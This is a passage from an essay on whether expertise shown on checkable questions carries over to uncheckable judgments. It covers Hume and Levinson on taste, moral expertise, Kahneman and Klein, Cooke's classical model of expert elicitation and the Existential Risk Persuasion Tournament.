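According to *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013), Levinson starts with works that have stood the test of time. Hume's example is Homer, who pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased them two thousand years later in Paris and London. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate such masterpieces, and the value of any work lies in its capacity to give them experiences that are rewarding in themselves. The man with the ballads should care about the critics' preferences because they point to rewards that he could have too,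 if he trained his taste. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson, argues that people want a standard of taste so that they can predict which works will give them most pleasure.

This is close to the company's reasoning about its biologists. The masterpieces serve as checkable questions, because the test of time provides answers that do not depend on the critic, and a novel published last week is the question that cannot be checked. Levinson has to assume that people who respond well to Homer are also better guides to the new novel. This may be false, because people who love the old masterpieces may have the least patience with anything unfamiliar. The test of time is also imperfect, since a work can last partly because schools keep teaching it.

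The idea that critics can predict enjoyment is at least testable. A researcher could assign some readers to follow a critic's recommendations for a year and let others choose for themselves, then ask both groups how much they enjoyed their books. If the first group enjoyed theirs more, that would answer Levinson's question for most readers, but not for someone who followed the advice faithfully and was bored.

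Levinson also worried that people who all approached the ideal would end up with the same taste. One of his replies is that ideal critics can still prefer different works among those they agree are equally good. Riggle doubts that such preferences are enough to make a critic's taste distinctive. Levinson's reply also matters to employers, because two raters who choose different essays from an equally good pair will give contradictory preference labels even though neither has made an error.

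### Moral experts and the missing check

Moral questions are harder in one respect, because many people who argue about them are convinced that there is a right answer. Sarah McGrath, a Princeton philosopher who shares this conviction, described a difficulty for it in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral truths, some people are presumably better at finding them, and it should make sense to take their word. It is not odd for a man to turn left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to. Yet it sounds odd if he says he believes eating meat is wrong because she told him so, even though it seems fine to him.

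In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert. She answered that it is hard because there is no independent way to check a moral expert's accuracy. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes, just as Goldman's car owner can check a mechanic. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian who judges actions by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, start from different theories and reach different conclusions. To decide which of them is right more often, people have to use their own moral judgment, which is what they wanted an expert to improve.

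A qualification test doesn't solve the problem. Singer has suggested five marks of a moral expert: sound reasoning, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect. An examiner could check most of these. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would pass. Professors would pass easily, yet they contradict each other on all kinds of moral questions. Some of them must therefore be wrong, and the criteria don't show which.

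Probably the best reply is that people can often recognise a cause of error without knowing the right answer. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, makes this reply to an earlier paper by McGrath (2008), in which she argued that, on controversial moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect a mistake in those who disagree with us than in ourselves. Sherman answers that someone's moral view may depend on a fallacy, a false belief about the facts, or a financial interest. McGrath has accepted an example of the last kind, agreeing with another critic that the abolitionists had good reason to think that the profits of the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. No independent check shows that money distorts moral views, but Sherman points out that it distorts many other kinds of view, and it would be surprising if morality were an exception.

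An employer can use this reply to exclude raters who reason badly, don't know the facts, or stand to gain from a particular answer. It is much less useful for ranking the people who remain. Singer and Korsgaard, for example, both reason competently, know the facts, and have no financial stake in the answer. However, Sherman tentatively argues that some current disputes are more one-sided than this, such as those over same-sex marriage and the equality of women.

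McGrath thinks ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. And someone who has usually come to accept a friend's view after disagreeing with her has a reason to trust her on the questions where they still disagree. Pierson and Gibert asked whether utilitarians deserve similar credit, because Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. McGrath agreed that this counts in the utilitarians' favour, although a fair comparison would also need the record of rival theories.

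This comparison judges people by what is believed now, so someone who anticipated present opinion scores well whether or not that opinion is right. Even if it is right about animals and women, we would still need a reason to think that a good record on those questions carries over to others. McGrath mentions the standard hard case for utilitarians, in which a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy person for his organs. Few people would accept that the surgeon should do this just because Bentham was right about animals.

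In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described a related difficulty, which he called the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's moral expertise, and the people who do need it know too little to tell whether the advice they receive is correct. They therefore can't identify the experts, even if experts exist. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, explains that people who defer to an expert concede that they can't fully evaluate the evidence themselves, so her competence becomes their main reason for believing her. If they can't judge her competence either, they have very little reason left to believe her.

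According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference looks suspicious because it amounts to deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. If nobody can verify anyone's credentials, that may explain why every adviser looks like an equal.

The credentials problem is weaker than it seems, because people can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have found. Someone stuck on a crossword clue can usually see that the solution fits once they hear it. Hume noticed that many people who perceive little beauty on their own can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. McGrath's example of coming round to a friend's view is a moral case. People can build a track record for an adviser from the questions on which they later decided the adviser was right.

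A persuasive adviser will win people over even on questions where he is wrong. A record of winning people over is therefore evidence of insight only if the person keeping it would have resisted a bad argument, and Cholbi's non-experts may not be able to resist one.

Easy moral questions wouldn't be much use as gold questions. Cholbi observes that almost everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people, and in favour of keeping promises. If nearly all raters answer a question correctly, their answers are almost no help in predicting which of them would do better on a hard one.

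### Separating the facts from the weights

Parts of a moral or aesthetic judgment may be factual, even when the whole is not. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* reports that hospital ethicists agree on a good deal, such as that patients with the capacity to decide for themselves have the right to make bad decisions. Many of the uncertain cases depend on empirical or clinical facts that an ethicist can get right or wrong, such as whether a particular patient has that capacity or whether an old directive still reflects her wishes. It is therefore useful to split an open-ended judgment into components, such as how feasible a plan is, and weights for how much each component matters.

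Suppose two of the company's biologists agree completely about the two research plans. Both score plan A at 9 for novelty and 4 for feasibility, and plan B at 5 and 8. One of them gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and feasibility 0.3:

Plan A: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5

Plan B: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

The other biologist reverses the weights, so plan B wins by 7.1 to 5.5. The two would give opposite preference labels, even though each could have scored 50 out of 50 on the company's questions. No factual test can tell them apart, because they agree on all the facts and differ only in what they want from a plan.

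Knowledge can still settle some disagreements of this kind. Suppose both biologists have overlooked a published technique that raises plan A's feasibility to 7. Once they learn of it, the one who cares more about feasibility scores A at 7.6 and B at 7.1, so both prefer A. A test that finds biologists who already know the technique would improve the company's choice, even though it doesn't measure their weights. If one plan is better on both components, it scores higher under any positive weights.

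That may be part of why people agree about Milton and Ogilby and argue about Ovid and Horace. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their experts ranked three reports at a time with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. When two experts judged the same pair of reports, they agreed 55.0% of the time, counting a tie from one and a winner from the other as a disagreement. The researchers report 82.9% agreement with a more lenient treatment of ties. On the stricter count, agreement was 73.1% for reports from the systems the experts ranked first and last of six, but only 55.3% for reports from the top two.

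The study also gives some evidence that experts weight the qualities of an answer differently. In a further round, the experts ranked the reports and also rated each one on relevance, coverage and citations, so Hwang and colleagues could compare each expert's rankings with their ratings. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely. Another's depended substantially more on whether the citations supported the claims, along with relevance. Qualities such as organisation and flow also seemed to matter more to some experts than to others. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a good answer is. That is plausible, but each expert's results in this round come from at most 30 pairs of reports, which isn't many for estimating several weights.

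The differences persisted even when experts knew more about the topic. In a follow-up, experts reviewed passages where they and an automated judge had disagreed about relevance. Some passages came from answers to questions near the expert's field, and others came from answers to questions the expert had written about a familiar topic. On the familiar topics, experts were less likely to defer to the automated judge and more likely to call the difference subjective.

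Some weights can be checked. If the company's only aim is to have a drug on the market within five years, how much novelty and feasibility contribute to that aim is a factual question, and past projects provide evidence. A biologist who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 could then be mistaken. The two biologists' weights can be tested against facts unless they express what the biologists want rather than what they think will work.

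Weights can also belong to someone other than the rater. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) argues that doctors often misjudge what their patients want. A surgeon may know exactly how much longer an operation lets people live and how often it leaves them in pain, and still recommend it to a patient who would choose a shorter life with less pain. The patient could tell her that she has misjudged these weights, but her scores on medical exams wouldn't reveal it.

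The company could avoid part of the problem by choosing the weights itself and asking the biologists only to score the components. It would still have to explain what a 9 for novelty means, because one biologist's 9 might otherwise be another's 7. It would also have to decide how to combine the scores. With equal weights, both plans average 6.5. One reason to multiply the scores instead of adding them is that a plan that can't work is worthless however novel it is. Multiplying puts plan B ahead, 40 to 36.

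## Whether the same skill serves both kinds of question

Even if the company has settled what "promising" means and one of the two plans is better, it still needs the biologists who did well on the 50 questions to be better than the others at picking that plan. Psychologists who study experts have mostly asked when experience makes people good at a task at all, but their answers also suggest where a skill is likely to stop helping.

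### Regularity and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman, a psychologist at Princeton, had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Klein had studied experts at work and wanted executives to use intuition more. They expected to disagree about a great deal but found that they agreed most of the time.

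Klein's evidence included firefighting commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would go, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had more than ten years of experience with fires. Other researchers had studied nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, and some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature.

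As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how the man would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he felt as certain about each new candidate as before.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that two conditions matter. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert can see are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have a chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. If someone buys a share and it rises the next day by chance,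 they get quick feedback but can learn nothing from it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same category as share prices, which is a worry for anyone who, like the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, wants probabilities of catastrophe by 2100.

These conditions apply to tasks, so one part of a professional's job can meet them while another does not. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. In their example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst may not know where the skill ends, and clients are unlikely to notice because the same person gives both opinions with the same confidence.

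Skill at one task can fail to carry over to another even when the two are closely related. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and specialists in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various psychological experiments. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they certainly knew the rules for working out the right number. They would have passed any exam on those rules, but their marks would have been a poor guide to the choices they made.

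### Judgments that never had feedback

If skill comes from feedback, high test scores may not show that an expert is good at uncheckable judgments, because she had no reliable way to check her earlier ones. A biologist learns within days whether an assay worked, but she may wait ten years to learn whether a research programme paid off, and that result also depends heavily on luck and on the people who ran it. She hardly ever learns what a rejected plan would have produced. After twenty years on grant committees she has had plenty of practice, but the only prompt feedback came from the other members, so she may mainly have learned which plans committees like.

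The objection doesn't apply to every uncheckable judgment, because the expert may have had feedback on many similar ones. When a radiologist reads a scan on Monday, nobody can check her reading until the surgeon operates on Friday, but she has learned from thousands of earlier scans that surgeons did check. Her employer can also test her on old scans. The objection is serious for kinds of judgment that nobody ever checks.

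An expert may be able to judge a case that can't be checked by reasoning from principles she learned on other cases. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge of a new design will stand, because it follows the same laws of mechanics as the old ones. A biologist who has seen many experiments fail for lack of a proper control can tell that a planned experiment without one won't answer its question, even if nobody ever runs it.

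This reply works if the same causes operate in both kinds of case, and if the expert has learned those causes and not just the signs that usually accompany them. For example, a few of the signs that the nurses relied on in newborns were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse with excellent results on adult wards would have misread those signs if she had applied what she learned there to a newborn. A doctor who understood why infection produces different signs in newborns would have had a better chance of reading them correctly.

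The test's value also depends on how much of the new judgment the old principles cover. Suppose that judging a research plan draws on several abilities that count equally and are unrelated to one another, and the company's 50 questions measure only one of them. The transfer correlation ρ is then about 0.71 (1/√2) with two abilities, 0.45 (1/√5) with five and 0.32 (1/√10) with ten. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and the company keeps the top fifth of a large pool, the expected gains are 0.89, 0.56 and 0.40 standard deviations. A test of one ability in five is therefore still worth giving, and it is worth more if people who are good at one of the abilities tend to be good at the others.

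Some evidence suggests that experts keep an advantage on problems without a clear method of solution. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* reports an experiment in which experts judged a moderately ill-structured problem more accurately than novices. The experts consulted fewer but more telling pieces of information, and they evaluated non-numerical information more consistently. The researchers had argued beforehand that experts' lead should be greatest on problems like this and smallest at the two extremes. That makes sense, because a novice can follow a set method if there is one, and an expert has nothing to work with if a problem has no structure. Choosing between two research plans probably falls between these extremes. But the experiment could measure accuracy only because its problem had an answer.

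People who know the right principles may still apply them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights in a formula to diagnose new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way every time. So instead of asking its best biologists for a verdict, the company might do better to find out how they weigh the features of a plan and apply those weights itself.

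### Shanteau's list

Before Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist James Shanteau had asked why some researchers admired experts while others thought little of them. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had been looking at different experts. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same. He proposed that an expert's performance depends heavily on features of the task:

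| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people accept some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats itself | each case is unique |
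| they get feedback | they get none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem divides into parts | the problem does not divide |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Shanteau classed livestock judges and chess masters as experts who perform well, and parole officers and stockbrokers as experts who perform badly. He put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups, as one would expect if expertise is fractionated, meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others.

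The company's 50 questions mostly fit the left-hand column, because enzymes behave the same way from one day to the next and every question has an answer. The choice between plans fits the right-hand column in several rows. Each plan is new, feedback is scarce, and success depends partly on what the team does when the first experiment fails. But the company can change some of these features by dividing the choice into parts and supplying decision aids, such as figures on how often similar projects have reached a clinical trial.

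The list doesn't show which features matter most. Tasks that repeat also tend to be predictable and to provide feedback, so comparing professions can hardly separate the effects of the three. The list also doesn't show how similar two tasks must be for skill to carry over from one to the other. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) similarly criticizes a later approach by Weiss and Shanteau for lacking a theory of how to judge the similarity of problems in real conditions, where context and content vary greatly.

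### Cooke's classical model

In formal expert elicitation, the same people answer seed questions and target questions in one sitting. Analysts use the answers to the seed questions to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers to the target questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced the best-known method, the classical model, in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain it with a study by Rothlisberger and colleagues, who wanted to estimate the cost of the damage done by foreign species that ships had brought into the North American Great Lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway.

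The 13 seed questions asked for facts about the lakes in 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. Nobody knew the answers yet, but official reports were about to provide them. The 41 target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what they would have been in 2006 and 2025 if the ships had never brought in any species.

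In the classical model, experts typically answer each question with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert's 5th percentile for the catch is 10 million pounds and her 95th is 30 million, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between them. Her three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, and she has given these probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

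When the answers arrive, the analyst counts how many fall into each of the expert's intervals, and compares the shares she achieved, s, with the shares she promised, p. For M seed questions, the mismatch is

mismatch = 2M · Σ s · ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose percentiles were exactly right would show a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. Analysts get this probability from a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, the best possible result is one answer in each outer interval and four in each inner one, which scores 0.83. If the outer intervals catch two answers each, the score is 0.10, and if they catch three each, it is 0.002.

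The score falls quickly for people whose ranges are too narrow, but small differences between good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions. The only difference was that four of the first expert's medians were exactly right. The formula counts an answer equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the first expert scored 0.39 and the second 0.83.

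Scoring accuracy alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores how informative each expert is. For each interval, the analyst divides the expert's probability by the share of the whole scale that the interval covers, then multiplies the logarithm of the result by that probability. The sum over the four intervals is the information score for that question. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose three percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one whose percentiles are 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

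An expert's combined score is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by their information score. Accuracy usually varies between experts by several orders of magnitude and information by a factor of about three, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving confident answers. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the rest get weights in proportion to their combined scores. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted mixture of the experts' distributions the best combined score on the seed questions, then uses that mixture for the target questions.

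In the Great Lakes study, seven of the nine experts received no weight, and the other two received 0.65 and 0.35. The expert with the highest information score had the lowest accuracy score, about two in a billion. On the seed questions, the weighted mixture scored 0.93 for accuracy, while a mixture that counted all nine experts equally scored 0.04. On the targets, the two mixtures had similar medians, but the equal mixture's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

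These nine experts were not unusually inaccurate. Colson and Cooke looked at about 320 established experts in 33 studies, and only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05. They also cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance. That is discouraging for Goldman's layperson, who may have only such ratings to go by.

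### Whether the weights work on new questions

Hanea and Nane say that one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on seed questions predicts performance on the target questions. Scoring the weighted mixture on the seed questions used to set the weights doesn't test this, because the weights were tuned to those questions and so have an advantage on them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, scored performance weights and equal weights this way for the same 33 studies, and performance weights had a higher combined score in all but one. (Their 2018 article counts 31 out of 33, because it lets an expert's weight vary from question to question.)

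In 2008 Robert Clemen tried a fairer comparison. For each seed question in turn, he calculated the weights from the other questions and used them to predict the answer to the one left out. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. That is not statistically significant, since if the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win in at least 9 of 14 studies about one time in five.

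Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with two experts and a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. If the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, both have done equally well, so a mixture that weights them by performance gives heads 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert did better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight of the second. The mixture then gives heads 68% and the missing tail 32%. The same happens in reverse if a head is removed. Removing a question raises the weight of the expert who did worse on it, and the mixture is then tested on that question. Over ten tosses, this makes the probability the mixture gives to the actual results about 100 times lower than if it had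 given heads 50% each time.

Cooke is right about the bias, and it also occurs outside the coin example. In a study of how pollution disperses in the air, which had 23 seed questions, leaving out a single question could put one expert's weight anywhere from 0.4 to 1. But the example doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's 14 studies. It weakens his evidence against performance weights but isn't evidence for them. Lin and Cheng later used Clemen's method twice, and found performance weights significantly better in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

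Other researchers divided the seed questions into two groups, one to set the weights and one to test them. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in every possible way for 62 studies. According to Cooke, performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the studies, and their combined score was on average more than twice as high. The median of the performance-weighted mixture was also closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of some 75 million predictions. Those predictions overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the result is useful because an expert can't bring a median closer to the truth by giving narrower ranges.

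Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to their 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies. The performance-weighted mixtures were less statistically accurate, with about 75% of the equal-weighted mixtures' accuracy score, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives an advantage of 1.5, close to the average of 1.44 that Colson and Cooke report for the combined score. They regard the loss of accuracy as small because accuracy scores on a single panel often differ by a factor of 10,000. That is reasonable if both mixtures are accurate enough to use, but someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might still prefer equal weights if their main fear is a range that is too narrow.

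### How little ten questions can show

Cooke also calculated how often a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time, would get a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated one. This happens 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. Cooke's rule of thumb is that it takes about 20 questions to separate such experts statistically. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even 50 questions aren't enough. Most studies use about ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 unless there are very many target questions or very little time.

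This also affects how to read the result from the 33 studies. With ten seed questions, setting aside 20% leaves only two for the test. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that such a short test can hardly measure accuracy, but say this doesn't favour either mixture. In Cooke's simulations, though, the overconfident expert's average accuracy score is 30% of the well-calibrated expert's with ten questions and 46% with five. Shorter tests bring the accuracy scores closer together but don't reduce a difference in the width of the ranges, which favours the narrower mixture. Performance weights are still ahead when half of the questions are in the test, but in 22 of the 33 studies instead of 26.

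Individual studies can also go against the average. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights on the questions used to set them, but did worse on the held-out questions, however Colson and Cooke divided the questions. The best predictor of where performance weighting would succeed was the accuracy of the panel's best expert, which suggests that weighting helps most when the panel includes an accurate expert. The number of experts and the number of seed questions didn't predict success.

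### From seed questions to targets

All of these comparisons use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. In Kane's terms, they test generalization, but the company with its research plans needs extrapolation. Colson and Cooke say that researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. People commission such studies when they don't expect to get the data. Even with more observations, range restriction would make the link between seed scores and target performance look weaker than it is, because each panel consists of established experts.

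The comparisons are still good evidence if the target questions are as similar to the seed questions as the seed questions are to one another. Only some of the targets in the Great Lakes study meet that condition. Estimating the fish catch for 2025 is like estimating it for 2006, except that it requires looking further ahead. Now that 2025 is over, somebody could compare the experts' estimates with whatever figures the agencies have collected. Estimating what the catch would have been if no foreign species had reached the lakes by ship requires reasoning about a world that never existed. None of the 13 seed questions tested that, and nobody can ever check the answers.

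Analysts therefore try to find seed questions close to the targets. Colson and Cooke say general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from exactly the right subject whose answers will appear soon after the session. The next best are questions from the right subject whose existing answers the experts haven't seen, or predictions in a neighbouring subject. They describe a study of how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster. An expert who understood both the parasite and the oyster could have used that knowledge to answer,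 though Hanea and Nane say it is still unclear how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

They also want seed questions to have exactly the same form as the target questions, because they see no reason to expect someone good at one type of task to be good at another. They cite two studies that compared how well experts estimated percentiles for single quantities with how well they judged the way quantities vary together. Experts who were better at one tended to be worse at the other. If the same were true of the company's biologists, their scores on multiple-choice questions would be a poor reason to trust their comparisons of research plans, even though both concern biology.

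Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested how much the relevance of seed questions matters. They weighted experts by their performance on either relevant seed questions or ones that most people would consider outside the subject, then compared the results on questions they had held back. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy, much as in the 33 studies. Surprisingly, it made no appreciable difference whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant questions.

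If irrelevant seed questions work as well as relevant ones, the weights may mostly reflect habits that people carry from one subject to another, such as how narrow a range they like to give, rather than knowledge of the subject. That would explain why the weighted mixtures gain in information and not in accuracy, but not why their medians are closer to the truth in the studies that Eggstaff and colleagues examined. Knowledge therefore probably plays some part when the seed questions are close to the subject.

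Hemming and colleagues also found that experts could not adapt their knowledge across very different subjects. How well a weighted combination of experts' judgments did on the seed questions, which were used to set the weights, was a poor guide to how well it did on unrelated questions. The researchers note that their study has limitations and call for more research. They advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to weight all the experts equally and look for other ways to improve their judgments. A company that followed this advice, and had no seed questions closer to its target than 50 about enzymes, controls and replications, would give all forty biologists equal weight.

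## From forecasts that resolve soon to forecasts that do not

Forecasting avoids several of the difficulties the company has with its research plans. Suppose someone estimates the probability that a country will use a nuclear weapon in war by 2030, and the probability that one will by 2100. The two questions differ only in the date, and both will eventually have an answer, so if skill at checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones anywhere, it should here. But anyone who needs the forecast for 2100 has to decide now whom to believe, and the only scores available come from questions that resolved within a few years.

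### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 of the 169 participants were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters by 2100.

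Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about the risk from AI and least about nuclear war. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

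By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

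Individual participants still failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

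The overall scores combine errors in opposite directions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Someone who generally expects slow change would have done badly on the Olympiad question and relatively well on the hydrogen one, so a forecaster's total score depends partly on which subjects the organisers chose.

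### What the near-zero correlation means

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views were most credible. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result leaves the transfer correlation, ρ, unknown, so it doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over to long-range forecasts. The institute compared short-run accuracy with opinions about 2100 because nobody knows yet how accurate those opinions are. Suppose the evidence justifies a 5% risk. If the more accurate half of the participants all say 5%, and the others are split evenly between 2% and 8%, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero, even though the accurate forecasters are all right and the others are all wrong. The correlation is also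 zero if accurate and inaccurate forecasters have the same mixture of views, in which case short-run skill doesn't help at all.

The outcome in 2100 will not show who is good at judging long-range risks either. The best scores on that question will go to the people with the lowest estimates if there has been no catastrophe, and to those with the highest if there has been one. Since the more accurate forecasters' estimates are neither higher nor lower than other people's, they will rank about average either way. Researchers would need many long-range questions to find out who judges such risks well.

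The result shows that knowing who did well on the 38 questions doesn't help someone choose between a 6% and a 1% chance of extinction. The scores don't support settling on a figure in between either.

Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. If the accurate forecasters had given lower estimates of catastrophic risk, the reason might have been that they judge the distant future better than others, or that they expect most things to stay as they are. Expecting little change earns good scores over three years, and it leads to low estimates of catastrophe whether or not those estimates are right.

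A real but modest relation between skill and estimated risk could also have gone undetected. The organisers recruited experts and proven forecasters, who probably differed less in skill than the general population, and a narrower range of skill makes correlations smaller. The scores also come from only 38 questions, several about closely related AI benchmarks, which limits their reliability. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 in a broad population. If the participants' spread of skill were half as wide, their correlation would be about 0.15, and if the scores had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would fall to about 0.10. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of that size, and only those beyond about 0.15 are statistically significant.

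The estimates for 2100 may be noisy too. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that when the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected by this than the public, but nobody had tested them. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions.

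More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. That would directly test whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over eight or 28 years, but not whether it predicts accuracy over 78 years.

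### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

A few 25-year forecasts can already be checked. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, as a small addition to a larger project on expert judgment. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them after the last outcomes were known, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

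In both 1988 and 1997, participants forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997, they also forecast secessions and border changes. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For the 1997 forecasts, people counted as experts on a topic if they had written about it, which made 11 experts on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. They spent about a minute on each country.

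The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On proliferation, experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

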